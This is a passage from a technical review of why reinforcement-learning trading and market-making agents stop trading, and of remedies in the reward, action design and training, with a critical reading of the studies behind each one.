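Each of these tests needs several random seeds. If 22% of training runs fail, as in Zeng and colleagues' fully observed market, a designer who trains three agents has a 47% chance of seeing no failures, and one who trains ten has an 8% chance. Tuna trained three agents per test period with the same data and settings, and in one period their Sharpe ratios were 3.37, −4.47 and 3.79.

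The no-trade share is more useful when the designer breaks it down by position and signal strength. An agent that has learned to trade selectively will trade more often when the signal is strong, while one that has collapsed will have much the same no-trade share whatever its position or the signal strength. Counting how often the agent is long, short and flat also shows whether it is in cash or stuck in a position. Tuna rejects any agent with fewer than 30 trades. This sensibly avoids judging a strategy on too little data, but it would also reject an agent that was right not to trade.

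To judge a market maker, the designer also needs its filled volume. Mohl and colleagues note that their rewards aren't adjusted for volume, so a better score may only reflect fewer trades. Suppose an agent loses 100 ticks on 1,000 fills early in training and 20 ticks on 50 fills later. Its total loss has fallen by 80% because it trades less, but its quoting hasn't improved, since its loss per fill has risen from 0.1 to 0.4 ticks.

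Finally, the designer should compare the agent's return with zero, as well as with other strategies. All ten of QuantJourney's Bitcoin agents beat buying and holding, including the one that lost 5.7%, because the price fell 10.6%. Tuna's comparisons include a strategy that is always flat, a simple moving-average rule and a random policy that trades about as often as the agent.

If a simple rule that uses the same information reliably earns more than zero after costs and penalties, the inactive agent has failed to learn. If no rule does, inaction is probably justified, as long as the search could have found a signal of realistic strength. But trying many rules on the same data will eventually turn up one that succeeds by chance. Tuna ran about 1,100 trials against the same final test period and selected one model, whose average profit in a live demonstration was only 0.55 standard errors above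 zero.

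## Remedies in the reward, the actions and the inventory limits

If an agent stops trading when it shouldn't, the simplest remedy is to remove its option not to trade. Lejmi tried this with the market maker from JaxMARL-HFT, after retraining it on Polymarket contracts that pay 1 or 0 depending on whether Bitcoin rises over a five-minute period. Each episode had 250 steps and typically covered the last two minutes before a contract paid out.

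### Removing the option not to trade

Lejmi's original agent could choose one of nine two-sided quotes or not trade. When Lejmi removed the no-trade action, the agent mostly switched to the widest remaining quotes. The best bid and ask were two ticks apart, and the agent quoted several ticks outside them, where its orders didn't fill. Lejmi gives no figures for this preliminary experiment, but the result makes sense because the reward hadn't changed, and an agent with no inventory earns zero whether its quotes go unfilled or it doesn't quote at all. Nand and Guney's market maker always outputs a bid and an ask, so it never had a no-trade action, but it also seems to have stopped trading by quoting wide.

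A designer could also remove the wide quotes, but the agent would then have to accept any fills near the market price. If those fills lose money on average, forcing the agent to quote makes its results worse, as Mohl and colleagues found.

*TradeR* (Suri, Shi and colleagues, 2021) tested a similar change on an agent that buys and sells shares. One network chooses the size of the order and another chooses whether to buy, sell or hold (make no transaction). The tests used minute-by-minute prices of 35 American shares from April 2019 to March 2020, with five random seeds per share. With the hold action, the agent's average return was higher for 31 of the 35 shares, and it sold less stock for 32. The average improvement was only about 6%, and for nearly every share the improvement was smaller than the variation between seeds. The 31 improvements also aren't independent, because all the shares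 went through the same year and the same crash.

The agent without a hold action may not have had to trade. In the pseudocode that Suri and colleagues published, "sell" sells a fraction of the shares the agent owns, so an agent that owns none can keep choosing it without trading. The pseudocode also includes no transaction costs, which removes one of the main reasons to hold. Its reward is the agent's cash balance, which falls when the agent buys shares, whatever those shares are worth. If the reported returns are sums of these rewards, the hold action may have raised the returns partly by helping the agent keep its cash.

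Suri and colleagues also saw inaction when they rewarded the agent for its profit since the start of the episode. The agent often made an early profit and then stopped trading. This makes sense if the agent receives its total profit so far as a reward at every step. A gain of $10 at step 100 would then add $10 to the reward at each of the remaining 9,900 steps, and any further trade would put that reward at risk. Rewarding only the change in profit avoids this, but they found that reward too noisy to learn from reliably.

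### Limits in place of penalties

Lejmi kept the no-trade action in the main experiments and changed how the agent's inventory is controlled, using a hard cap that blocks fills that would take it above four units. Unlike an inventory penalty, the cap doesn't reduce the reward when inventory is below the limit, but at the limit the agent has to refuse good fills along with bad ones.

A designer can also combine a limit with a penalty. In Cheridito and Weiss's experiments, the same penalty reduced risk far more in some settings than in others, so they suggest varying its strength with market conditions.

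Lejmi's second control is a loss limit. Once the agent has lost a set number of ticks in an episode, it can only close existing positions until the episode ends. The limit starts at 120 ticks and tightens to 30 over the first 30% of training, so the agent can lose more while it is still learning. But under the tight limit, an agent that is 30 ticks down can't recover the loss even if its next quotes would have been profitable.

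The original agent observed only the spread and its own inventory. The redesigned agent also observed prices and order sizes at five levels on each side of the book, the imbalance between buy and sell orders, recent volatility and the time remaining. It had more quotes to choose from, 17 in all, including some as far as 13 ticks from the best prices and four on only one side of the book. An agent already long in a falling market could therefore offer to sell without offering to buy. Lejmi also trained the network to forecast the mid-price.

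On contracts from a later day, the redesigned agent lost an average of 9.6 ticks per episode, compared with 46.1 for the retrained baseline. During training it chose not to trade on 4.4% of steps, compared with 19.2% for the baseline. Lejmi concludes that the improvement didn't come from withdrawing from the market.

The trading volume suggests that some of the improvement came from trading less. The redesigned agent traded 0.032 units per step, or about 8 per episode, while the baseline traded 0.056, or about 14. The redesigned agent quoted more often but traded 43% less, possibly because many of its quotes were too wide to fill. If it had lost as much per unit as the baseline, the lower volume alone would have reduced its loss to about 26 ticks, accounting for 20 of the 36.5 ticks of improvement. The rest came from losing less per unit, about 1.2 ticks instead of 3.3.

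The no-trade share may also leave out steps on which the loss limit stopped the agent from quoting. Lejmi defines it as the share of steps on which the agent selects the no-trade action, but doesn't explain how to count steps after the agent reaches the loss limit. If the agent selected a quote and the limit blocked it, the step would presumably count as trading. The limit would need to block quotes on only about 15% of steps for the two agents to have been out of the market equally often. Reporting the share of steps with an order in the book would show how often each agent was in the market.

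### What the comparison can and can't separate

Lejmi changed the observations, the quotes, the cap and the loss limit together, so the comparison can't show which change helped. The redesigned agent's training result improved from −101 to −23 ticks over the first 0.8 million steps. Lejmi argues that the cap alone can't explain so large a gain. But the loss limit was tightening over almost exactly the same period, and a tighter limit reduces losses even if the agent learns nothing.

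It is also unclear whether the limits replaced the inventory penalty. Lejmi writes that both agents trained on the same reward, and that the baseline's reward included a quadratic penalty. If the redesigned agent kept that penalty, its removal can't explain why the agent chose inaction less often. If the penalty was dropped, the two rewards were different, which contradicts Lejmi's description. Lejmi concludes that the limits prevented the collapse, but acknowledges in the results chapter that the comparison doesn't isolate their effect.

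The baseline hadn't collapsed very far into inaction. Its no-trade share was 19.2%, well below the 61.1% to 97.7% that Lejmi cites for the original agent. It lost 3.3 ticks per unit, so it was probably trading too much. The redesign reduced the losses of an active agent, but it hasn't been tested on one that has almost stopped trading.

### Separating quoting from risk

By the end of training, the redesigned agent earned money on the spread but lost more than that on its inventory. Lejmi therefore divided the job between two agents that learn at the same time. One, the quoter, posts the bids and asks. The other, the risk manager, can close a quarter, a half or all of the losing, winning, long or short positions, or any one of up to eight positions. It closes them immediately at the best available price, which means paying the spread.

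In the simplest version, the quoter's reward is the spread it captures. The risk manager's reward is the change in the value of the inventory, minus the cost of closing positions. The two rewards add up to the pair's total profit, but the quoter has no reason to avoid informed traders because the risk manager takes the loss. Suppose a fill earns 1 tick and the price then moves 3 ticks against the pair. The pair loses 2 ticks, but the quoter still receives a reward of 1.

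Lejmi tried two corrections. The first mixes each agent's own reward with half of the pair's total, which gets a weight of 30%. This lowers the quoter's reward for the bad fill to +0.4. The second is a markout charge, which subtracts 30% of the price move over the five steps after a fill. On its own, it lowers the reward to +0.1. The final version uses both, with the markout charge at 15%, and the reward becomes −0.05. It also phases in the markout charge and adds a loss limit that tightens from 240 ticks to 15. Even in this version, the quoter would gain from a fill that costs the pair 1 tick.

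In the table, the results come from new data and the no-trade shares from training. The last two columns are calculated from the average volume per step, so the losses per unit are approximate:

| Model | Result per episode (ticks) | No-trade share | Units traded per episode | Loss per unit (ticks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained baseline | −46.1 | 19.2% | 14 | 3.3 |
| Redesigned single agent | −9.6 | 4.4% | 8 | 1.2 |
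| Pair, separate rewards | −72.3 | 1.6% | 28 | 2.6 |
| Pair, mixed rewards | −41.0 | 4.7% | 17 | 2.4 |
| Pair, markout charge | −5.9 | 20.4% | 8 | 0.7 |
| Pair, both corrections and loss limit | −4.3 | 19.7% | 5.5 | 0.8 |

With separate rewards, the pair did worse than the baseline. Its results on new data fell from −47.3 to −71.5 ticks over the last three quarters of training, while its training rewards kept improving. It also traded more and held larger positions, as one would expect when bad fills don't reduce the quoter's reward.

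The markout charge made the largest difference. It cut the loss per unit by more than two thirds, so the quoter was probably choosing better fills. But it also raised the no-trade share from 1.6% to 20.4% and cut volume by 71%. Lejmi's rule treats an improvement as withdrawal if it comes with a large rise in the no-trade share, so this one would count at least partly as withdrawal. The final version did slightly better than the markout charge alone, but only because it traded less, since its loss per unit was no lower.

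An agent that never quoted would have scored zero, better than all six averages. The results were more encouraging in a separate test, where Lejmi ran the final policies of the four pairs on 48 stretches of new data, always taking the action with the highest probability under the policy. The pair with the markout charge alone made a total of 133 ticks and lost money in 6 of the 48 stretches. The pair with both corrections and the loss limit made 67 ticks and lost money in 8. These totals average only 2.8 and 1.4 ticks per stretch, and Lejmi describes the results as collapsing onto zero, so a few good stretches may account for much of the profit.

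The order of the two best versions also differs between the tests, and Lejmi trained each model only once. Results for Zeng and colleagues' agents depended heavily on the random seed, so a gap of 1.6 ticks between two single runs is little evidence of a real difference. The simulator also charged no fees, although Polymarket's published rules include them. Fees on the risk manager's immediate orders could easily exceed profits this small.

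### An agent that can't stay out of the market

Making inaction harder to choose can lead agents to trade too much. In *Enhancing Financial Algorithms for Pairs Trading using Reinforcement Learning*, Petre-Luca (2026) trained PPO agents to trade pairs of related shares, such as Visa and Mastercard. Pairs traders buy one share and short the other when the gap between their prices is unusually large, betting that it will return to its average. When the gap is normal, there is nothing to bet on and it is better to hold cash, which earned 5% a year in these tests.

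One agent, the constrained agent, could only choose the size and direction of a hedged position in both shares. Another, the free agent, could choose the two positions independently. Petre-Luca compared them with a simple rule that opens a position when the gap is two standard deviations from its average, closes it once the gap is within half a standard deviation, and otherwise holds cash. The table gives average results for 2020 to 2023 with trading costs of 10 bp, using four training runs per agent:

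| Shares | Strategy | Sharpe ratio | Annual return | Average share of capital invested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visa and Mastercard | Constrained agent | −0.36 | 3% | 83% |
| | Free agent | 0.36 | 10% | 29% |
| | Simple rule | 0.11 | 5% | 43% |
| McDonald's and Yum | Constrained agent | −0.39 | 2% | 84% |
| | Free agent | 0.19 | 6% | 13% |
| | Simple rule | 0.24 | 7% | 29% |

The constrained agent would have earned more by keeping all its money in cash. It had learned which direction to trade, since across all eight pairs its returns tended to rise and fall with those of the simple rule (a correlation of 0.65). But it hadn't learned when to stay out of the market. In one illustrative episode, it was out only 11% of the time with trading costs and 3% without them. Its Sharpe ratios without costs are uncertain, because Petre-Luca's table gives 0.32 and −0.15 for the two pairs while the text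 gives 0.22 and 0.11, but both sets are below the rule's 0.65 and 0.43.

How the agents express their choices may explain some of the difference. The constrained agent outputs one number between −1 and +1, which must be very close to zero for it to hold cash. Small errors around zero leave it with small positions that it keeps adjusting. The free agent has a separate output for the total amount invested, and the network only has to push that output to its minimum to hold all cash. In the same episode with costs, the free agent was out of the market 65% of the time.

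The free agent's results need some caution, because without costs it tended to own both shares in a mostly rising market. Its Sharpe ratio for McDonald's and Yum also varied widely between runs, by about 0.47 either way. Petre-Luca proposes letting a rule decide when to enter a trade and an agent decide how large it should be, but hasn't tested this. This division would stop the agent from betting when the gap is normal, but also from learning to trade on smaller gaps when that would be profitable.

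### Paying the agent to trade

A designer can also make the reward depend on how much the agent trades. Lejmi tried scaling the reward by volume "to no avail", but did not give the formula or the results.

This failure isn't surprising. Dividing the reward by volume means an agent no longer benefits from trading less while choosing worse fills. But it doesn't make losing fills profitable, and an agent that never trades will probably still score zero, which beats any average loss per fill. Dividing by volume can even discourage profitable trading, because a single fill that earns 0.5 ticks scores higher than 100 fills that earn 0.3 each.

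A charge for inactivity can make trading more attractive than doing nothing, but its effect depends on which kind of inactivity it covers. Suppose that returns are unpredictable and trading costs 2 bp per unit. If the designer charges 0.1 bp for each step without a position, an agent can buy one unit and hold it, and after 40 steps the avoided charges cover the 4 bp cost of buying and selling. The agent then takes on market risk even though it can't predict returns. If the designer charges 3 bp for each step without a trade, the agent does best to trade one unit at every step, because that costs only 2 bp. A market maker charged for not quoting can avoid the charge by posting quotes too wide to be filled.

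A charge for holding no position would also distort the final policy if it were big enough to prevent the early drift towards inaction. The untrained agent from the earlier section holds a random position with probability p and pays an average trading cost of c(2p − p²) per step. A charge of d for each flat step adds d(1 − p) to that cost. When p is close to zero, raising p lowers the total cost only if d is greater than 2c, which is 4 bp in this example. With a charge that high, an agent that has learned to trade would hold a position that loses 3 bp per step instead of holding cash.

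Some designs penalise missed opportunities instead. Felizardo and colleagues list a reward function that rewards avoided losses and penalises missed profits. *Trading-R1* (2025) trains a language model to choose one of five recommendations, from strong sell to strong buy. A recommendation to hold receives a reward if the share's return stays close to the market's and a penalty if it doesn't.

These rewards can penalize sensible inaction because they are calculated with hindsight. Suppose a share is equally likely to beat the market by 5% or fall behind it by 5%, and nothing in the data predicts which. Holding is the sensible choice, but it is penalized every time. *Trading-R1* counteracts this by subtracting a trading cost from the reward for correct calls and increasing the penalty for wrong ones. Whether the model learns to hold or to guess depends on the relative sizes of the trading cost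 and the penalties, and on whether it can predict the share's performance.

A designer can also reward the agent for keeping a position. *Decomposable Reward Modeling and Realistic Environment Design for Reinforcement Learning-Based Forex Trading* (2026) adds a small bonus while an open position is profitable and its drawdown is limited, along with a penalty for trading too often. The weights are 0.03 and 0.02, compared with 1.00 for profit after costs. These terms discourage the agent from selling whatever it has just bought. But because the bonus rewards something other than profit, an agent may hold a winning position after its expected return has gone.

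### Subtracting a benchmark

Subtracting the market's return from the agent's reward does not change the difference in reward between policies, because the market's return is the same whatever the agent does. An agent in cash earns a negative reward whenever the market rises, but it has no added incentive to trade. If the market gains 100 bp, a policy that earned 80 bp scores −20 and one that stayed in cash scores −100, so they are still 80 bp apart.

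*Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (Dietterich, Trimponias and Chen, 2018) proves that if a designer removes a part of the reward that depends only on things the agent can't influence, any policy that is best for the remaining reward is also best for the original one. An inactivity charge doesn't meet this condition, because the agent can avoid it by trading.

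Subtracting a benchmark can still change what an agent learns in a limited training run, because it changes which actions have noisy rewards. Ignoring costs, a position h earns hr when the market returns r, and (h − 1)r after the subtraction. A long position (h = 1) then earns exactly zero at every step, while staying flat earns −r. The long position now has the certain reward that made cash easy to learn, so an agent that might have settled into cash could settle into buying and holding instead.

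Abate, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Feature-driven reinforcement learning for intraday photovoltaic trading*, used subtraction to make an agent's reward less noisy. Their agent trades for a solar plant that has promised a certain output a day ahead. Any difference between promised and actual output is settled at an "imbalance price", and the agent can reduce that difference by trading beforehand. The paper reports that when imbalance prices were high, the usual reward led agents to stop trading, because the money from settlement obscured the much smaller gains from trades.

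Suppose the plant produces 2 MWh more than promised and the imbalance price is €200 per MWh. Doing nothing earns €400, and selling 1 MWh beforehand at €205 raises the total to €405. With a 2 MWh shortfall, doing nothing costs €400. The agent has to detect a €5 gain among swings of about €400, which would take about 25,600 trades by the earlier standard (an average two standard errors above zero). Abate and colleagues subtract what the plant would have earned without trading from the reward, which leaves only the €5. If that gain varied with a standard deviation of €20, 64 trades would be enough. They report that the subtraction reduced the variance of the reward by three orders of magnitude.

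In tests covering 2023 and 2024 in four Nordic price zones, the agent reduced the average yearly cost of these differences from €99,900 to €80,000 for a 10 MW plant. A simple rule that traded on every forecast revision reduced it further, to €70,600, but its results varied more. None of the five benchmarks was an agent trained on the usual reward, so these figures don't show how much the subtraction helped.

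The proof by Dietterich and colleagues also applies only to the expected total reward, whereas Abate and colleagues trained with CVaR, which gives more weight to the agent's worst days. Once the designer has subtracted the result of not trading from the reward, inaction has a CVaR of exactly zero, while almost any real trading policy does worse than inaction on some days. Giving those days enough weight would make inaction the best policy again.

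Removing a reward the agent can't influence can add noise if the agent's trades offset that reward. Dietterich and colleagues show that removal reduces the variance only if the variance of the removed part is greater than −2 times its covariance with the rest. Suppose an agent has sold an option whose value swings with a standard deviation of 20 bp, and its hedge offsets 80% of each swing. The standard deviation is 4 bp for the option and hedge combined, but 16 bp for the hedge alone. If the designer removed the option's gains and losses from the reward but kept a variance penalty, the hedge would only add variance, and the agent would do best not to hedge.

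## Remedies in exploration and training

An agent can stop trading because it makes too few trades to learn from, or because it closes good trades too early. Changing the reward to prevent this may also change which policy is best, as a penalty for inactivity does. Other methods keep the final reward and change how the agent learns.

### Rewards for positions the agent did not take

When an agent's trades don't move the price, past prices show what every position would have earned. Huang (2018), in *Financial Trading as a Game*, built a training method called action augmentation on this. Suppose the agent is flat, trading costs 2 bp per unit and the price rises by 5 bp. Staying flat earned zero, but going long would have earned +3 bp and going short −7 bp. The market looks the same afterwards in all three cases, and only the agent's position differs. The agent can therefore update its estimate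 for every action a:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [R(a) + γ max Q(s′ₐ, ·) − Q(s, a)]

Here R(a) is the reward that action a would have earned, and s′ₐ is the next state with the position that a leads to. Huang trained a neural network on the squared errors for all three actions together. The agent always took the action with the highest estimate and never traded at random.

Action augmentation removes the delay that comes from rarely trying an action. The exploring agent described earlier needed 96,000 steps to try going long 1,600 times. With augmentation, it needs 1,600 steps. The hot stove effect also disappears, because the agent keeps learning about a trade after it has stopped making it. But returns are as noisy as before. Ignoring costs, the reward for going short is the negative of the reward for going long, so the three rewards at each step contain only one observation of the market.

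Huang's updates also start from the position the agent holds. An agent that is always flat learns about buying but not about holding, so its estimate for buying relies on an untrained estimate of what the long position is worth afterwards. *Learning FX Trading Strategies with FQI and Persistent Actions* (Riva, Bisi and colleagues, 2021) avoided this by adding every combination of starting position and action to the training data. With three positions, each price change provides nine examples, including some in which the agent is already long and can learn that holding beats selling.

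Policy-gradient agents would benefit less from knowing every action's reward. This knowledge removes the randomness of sampling actions, but the gradient still contains the factor p(1 − p), where p is the probability of trading, so an agent that hardly ever trades would still change slowly.

Huang tested action augmentation on 12 currency pairs, using 15-minute data from 2012 to 2017. Agents that used it returned an average of 23.8% a year, compared with 17.4% for agents that chose 10% of their actions at random. The random-action agents made money on 11 of the 12 pairs, so they hadn't stopped trading. The test therefore doesn't show whether action augmentation gets agents that have stopped trading to start again.

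Better learning may also explain less of the difference than it seems to. Huang's agents learned while they traded, so the returns of the exploring agents presumably include their random trades. They would have made about 2,400 random choices a year. Moving to a random position and back takes up to two units of trading on average, at about 0.08 bp per unit, so the random choices could have cost as much as 3.9 percentage points a year, more than half of the 6.4-point difference.

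The extra rewards also did not ensure that agents stopped trading when they should. At the highest trading cost Huang tried, 0.2 bp, the agents lost 3.4% and 3.8% a year on two pairs, while holding cash would have lost nothing.

The method assumes that the agent's trades don't affect the market and that every order executes at the next opening price. If a large purchase pushes the price up for several steps, the recorded path no longer shows what the buyer would have earned. The choice of cost model can also affect returns substantially. In *Realistic Market Impact Modeling for Reinforcement Learning Trading Environments* (2026), an agent trained with TD3, an actor-critic method, returned 32% on new data under a nonlinear impact model and 26% under a flat 10 bp charge.

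The second assumption fails for a market maker. If the market maker didn't post a quote, the designer can't be sure whether the quote would have filled or where the price would have gone afterwards. A simulator can return to the same moment and try each quote, much as Wong and Campajola did to check their critic, but the result depends on how realistically the simulated traders behave.

### Holding each choice for several steps

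Under action persistence, the agent decides only every k steps and keeps its position in between. In the fading-signal example, this raises the return on a purchase before costs from 1 bp at k = 1 to about 6.5 bp at k = 10. Every purchase lasts long enough to show that holding is profitable, so the agent doesn't have to discover this by chance. At c = 2 bp, buying is profitable on average once k is at least 3, even if the agent chooses its next position at random.

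A larger k also makes the agent slower to react. Consider an agent that goes long when the signal is positive and short when it is negative, but checks only every k steps. Suppose the signal is normally distributed around zero, keeps 90% of its value each step and has an average size of 1 bp. The last column gives this agent's average profit after costs:

| Steps held, k | Return on one purchase before costs | After buying and selling | Profit per step from following the signal |
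|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 bp | −3.0 bp | 0.43 bp |
| 5 | 4.1 bp | +0.1 bp | 0.58 bp |
| 10 | 6.5 bp | +2.5 bp | 0.50 bp |
| 20 | 8.8 bp | +4.8 bp | 0.35 bp |

A single purchase always looks better with a longer holding period, but the whole strategy does best with a holding period of around four or five steps. With longer periods, the agent loses more from acting on old signals than it saves in trading costs.

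Riva and colleagues tested holding periods of one, five and ten minutes in currency trading. They used fitted Q-iteration (FQI), which repeatedly estimates action values from a fixed set of historical data, here with decision trees. Each round lets the agent plan one decision further ahead but also adds estimation errors. With a longer holding period, the agent needs fewer rounds to plan over the same stretch of time.

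The agents trained on data from 2017 and 2018, and Riva and colleagues used 2019 to choose the settings. Positions were $100,000, and trading cost $1 per unit, or 0.1 bp. These are the returns for 2020, averaged over two runs:

| Currencies traded against the US dollar | 1 minute | 5 minutes | 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euro | −1.5% | 6.9% | 1.7% |
| British pound | −11.3% | 14.3% | 6.4% |
| Euro and pound | −10.1% | 14.8% | 3.0% |
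| Australian dollar | −15.1% | 3.6% | 8.8% |
| New Zealand dollar | −11.2% | 0.9% | −0.5% |
| Australian and New Zealand dollars | 8.4% | 10.1% | 6.8% |

The five-minute agents did best in five of the six cases. The one-minute agents mostly lost money, so their problem was bad trading rather than inaction. All the agents learned from every combination of position and action, so the experiment doesn't show how well persistence works on its own.

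Riva and colleagues attribute the improvement to a better ratio of signal to noise. In the fading-signal example, with returns that vary by 20 bp per step, the ratio doubles from 0.05 for a one-step trade to 0.10 for a ten-step trade. But each ten-step trade uses ten times as much price data. Distinguishing its average return before costs from zero takes about 3,800 steps, compared with 1,600 for the one-step trade. Persistence makes a profitable trade easier to find but doesn't reduce the history needed to confirm that the signal is real.

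The best holding period may also change over time. In Riva and colleagues' test on the euro against the dollar, five minutes was best. Monaco and colleagues later compared the same three periods on the same currencies, using an actor-critic method. Their agents finished 2021 with similar returns, but in 2022 the ten-minute agent did much better than the others. A designer who had chosen five minutes would have had no reason to switch based on the 2021 returns.

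### Raising costs gradually

A designer can also let the agent learn to trade while trading is cheap. Karzanov and colleagues raised the cost during training according to

cost at step x = full cost × (x/S)ᵃ

where S is the length of the increase, 100 episodes in their case, and a sets its shape. After step S the agent faced the full cost. It also observed the current cost, so one network could learn to behave differently at different costs.

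The fading-signal example suggests why this should help. In that example, an agent that still acts at random gains from buying only while the cost is below 0.75 bp. If the cost rises in a straight line to 2 bp, it stays below 0.75 bp for the first 37.5% of the increase. With a = 2 it stays below for 61%, and with a = 0.5 for only 14%. The agent needs to learn to keep its positions before the cost passes 0.75 bp. The same schedule could raise a risk or inventory penalty from zero. Lejmi's loss limit, which tightened during training, was based on a similar idea.

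Karzanov and colleagues averaged 20 runs for each version of their agent. The version that combined rising costs, synthetic price data and their own reward did best on new data, while a version with rising costs but no synthetic data did less well. They don't quantify these differences.

Their reward also makes the result hard to apply to other agents. It compares the return on the agent's allocation with the return on an ideal allocation chosen with knowledge of future prices. The trading cost affects which allocation counts as ideal, but the reward never subtracts the cost of the agent's own trades. Raising the cost therefore changed the ideal allocation without directly making trading more expensive for the agent.

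A gradual increase could also leave the agent with habits that suit cheap trading. When trading is free, it makes sense to switch between long and short whenever the signal changes sign, which the signal in the first table of this section does on about one step in seven. At c = 2 bp, an agent that kept switching this often would pay 0.57 bp per step out of the 1 bp it earned, and at c = 4 bp it would lose money. If the agent had become almost certain of its choices while trading was cheap, the shrinking gradient would also make this habit slower to unlearn.

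No published study seems to have isolated this effect. Karzanov and colleagues saw cautious behaviour persist when they carried agents over from one historical period to the next. Because the more conservative agents tended to get stuck in poor allocations, the researchers recommend carrying over less risk-averse ones. In *Reinforcement Learning based Constrained Optimal Control* (2025), which isn't about finance, agents first learned to complete a task quickly and then trained for another 40 million steps to do it with as little action as possible. Only two of the reward settings compared minimised the agents' actions. The others may have failed because the agents kept their earlier behaviour or simply because of the reward weights.

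A direct test would need a market with a known best policy, such as the one Zeng and colleagues built. The designer could train some agents at full trading costs throughout and others with costs that rise gradually to that level, give both groups plenty of training at full costs, and compare their turnover with that of the best policy.

Koh, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Curriculum Learning and Imitation Learning for Model-free Control on Financial Time-series*, also made training gradually harder, starting with heavily smoothed price data and reducing the smoothing in stages until the agent trained on the original prices. They report that agents trained this way did better on new data than agents trained without smoothing. However, smoothing addresses noise rather than the cost of early trades.

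### Starting from demonstrations

An agent that begins by copying a competent trader should learn from the start that holding a position can be profitable. It is less obvious whom to copy. In a second experiment, Koh and colleagues used an oracle with access to future prices and rewarded the agent for choosing positions close to the oracle's. They conclude that imitation should be used with caution.

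Copying an oracle can produce inaction. Suppose the signal predicts a gain of 1 bp, returns vary by 20 bp and trading is free. The price then rises 52% of the time, so the oracle is long that often and short the other 48%. If the agent's score depends on the squared distance from the oracle's position, its best choice is the oracle's average position, which is only 0.04 units long. If the score uses the plain distance, as Koh and colleagues' did, the best choice with a single asset is to be fully long, however weak the signal is. The agent doesn't learn from either score whether the signal is strong enough to cover a trading cost.

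Karzanov and colleagues also tried starting their agent from an oracle's decisions. They tested three kinds of imitation learning, but all were very sensitive to their settings and none improved on training from scratch.

Demonstrations from traders who can't see the future avoid this problem, because the agent can base its decisions on the same information. *Learning Stock Trading Policies via Barycenter-Based Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combined the records of up to five expert traders for shares in the Dow Jones index. Using more experts helped, but weighting weaker and stronger experts equally produced a less reliable example to copy.

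None of these studies tested demonstrations on agents that had stopped trading. Later training can also undo a good start, as it did for the bidders in *Zero Collapse* that began with winning bids.

### Networks that output a no-trade band

A designer can also build a no-trade region into the network itself. Imaki, Imajo and colleagues (2021), in *No-Transaction Band Network*, trained a network to output a lower limit L and an upper limit U instead of a position. The new position is

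hₜ = min(max(hₜ₋₁, L), U)

If the limits are 0.4 and 0.6, an agent that holds 0.5 units does nothing and one that holds 0.7 sells 0.1. The limits don't depend on the current position, so the network doesn't need it as an input. It therefore learns a simpler function than a network that outputs a different trade for every position.

Imaki and colleagues used this network to hedge a 30-day option with one trade a day. The network reached its best result in fewer than 100 rounds of training, each with 50,000 simulated price paths, while an ordinary network still hadn't settled after 1,000. They measured quality by the lowest price at which a risk-averse seller would be willing to sell the option, since a better hedge lets the seller charge less. The table shows how far trading costs raised that price. The formula is the cube-root approximation for small costs:

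| Trading cost | Band network | Ordinary network | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 bp | 0.27% | 0.33% | 0.28% |
| 9.1 bp | 2.1% | 2.7% | 2.9% |
| 15 bp | 2.6% | 3.6% | 4.2% |
| 67 bp | 2.6% | 8.0% | 12.5% |

At trading costs of 15 bp and above, the band network's result stops changing because the network has learned not to hedge at all. This is clearly justified at 67 bp because, for an asset priced at 1, removing all the risk would be worth about 0.0006, but buying the half unit initially needed for a full hedge would cost 0.0034. The ordinary network kept trading when it shouldn't have, which is the opposite error to false inaction.

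The band network didn't always learn to stop hedging. For a second type of option, the results at high costs varied widely between the five runs. The published averages and standard deviations are consistent with four runs that stopped and a fifth that kept buying about half a unit.

A band could also trap an agent in inaction. While the position is inside the band, moving either limit slightly does not change the position, so the limits receive no gradient. If an agent starts with no position and its band includes zero on every path, training will not narrow the band. Imaki and colleagues suggest a small slope to help gradients pass, but it applies only when the position is outside the band.

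Two features made Imaki and colleagues' problem easier than most trading problems. Their network started from the standard formula for the ideal hedge and learned how far to let the position stray from it, whereas a speculative agent has no such formula. They also calculated the gradient directly from simulated profits, so the network didn't have to discover by trial and error what each position would earn.

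Agents can learn something like a no-trade band without having one built in. The agent in *Option Hedging with Risk Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) left its hedge alone until the ideal hedge moved outside a "comfort zone", which was wide at low risk aversion but narrow or absent when risk aversion was high. Colombi and colleagues' PPO agent (2026) also followed its benchmark more smoothly once trading had a cost. A built-in band may therefore help mainly by speeding up learning.

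### Deciding separately when to trade

LICRA, the method introduced in *Timing is Everything* (Mguni, Sootla and colleagues, 2022), splits the agent into two policies. One proposes an action, and the other decides whether to take it or do nothing. It is meant for problems where every action has a minimum cost. An ordinary agent has to compare doing nothing with every other action in every state, while LICRA treats acting or not as a separate yes-or-no choice.

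LICRA was tested on a version of Merton's investment problem with 75 steps. At each step the agent could move 10% of its holding in one asset to the other, for a fee of 1, or do nothing. Its only reward was twice the square root of its final wealth. Over 20 random seeds, LICRA with PPO averaged 26.40 and ordinary PPO averaged 19.60. These scores are equivalent to a guaranteed final wealth of 174 and 96. The difference of 78 is close to the 75 in fees for trading at every step, so the ordinary agent was probably trading almost constantly.

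LICRA also did better on two tasks outside finance where, as in the finance task, acting too often reduced the reward. On a simulated moon landing with a penalty for each use of the engines, LICRA with PPO scored 58.8, compared with 49.8 for ordinary PPO. On a driving task with a penalty for accelerating and braking, the corresponding scores were 2.63 and 0.24.

The split could make an agent that already trades too little trade even less. In the published algorithm, the policy that proposes actions learns only from steps on which the gate let an action through. If its early proposals lose money, the gate learns to close, and the proposing policy then has few steps to learn from. Mguni and colleagues prove that a Q-learning version converges to the best policy, but the proof doesn't cover PPO or the other actor-critic method used in their main experiments. A designer with historical prices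 could train the proposing policy on every step by calculating the rewards its proposals would have earned, although Mguni and colleagues didn't try this.

*Stochastic Games with Minimally Bounded Action Costs* (2024) extends the approach to several competing players and describes research on this kind of learning as sparse.

### Matching the remedy to the cause

| Cause | Remedy | Main limitation |
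|---|---|---|
| The agent rarely trades, so it learns slowly | Rewards for every position | Doesn't work for fills or lasting price impact |
| The agent closes good trades too early | Action persistence, or demonstrations by traders who hold | Slower reactions, or copied mistakes |
| Random trades are too expensive early in training | Costs that rise from zero | May leave a habit of trading too much |
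| A few large updates push the policy into inaction | Step-size control and a better starting policy | Can't correct a critic that ranks actions wrongly |
| The policy settles on one action too soon | Entropy bonus | Adds losing trades and weakens once trading is rare |
| The agent observes the signal through too much noise | Filtering | Needs a reasonable model of the signal |
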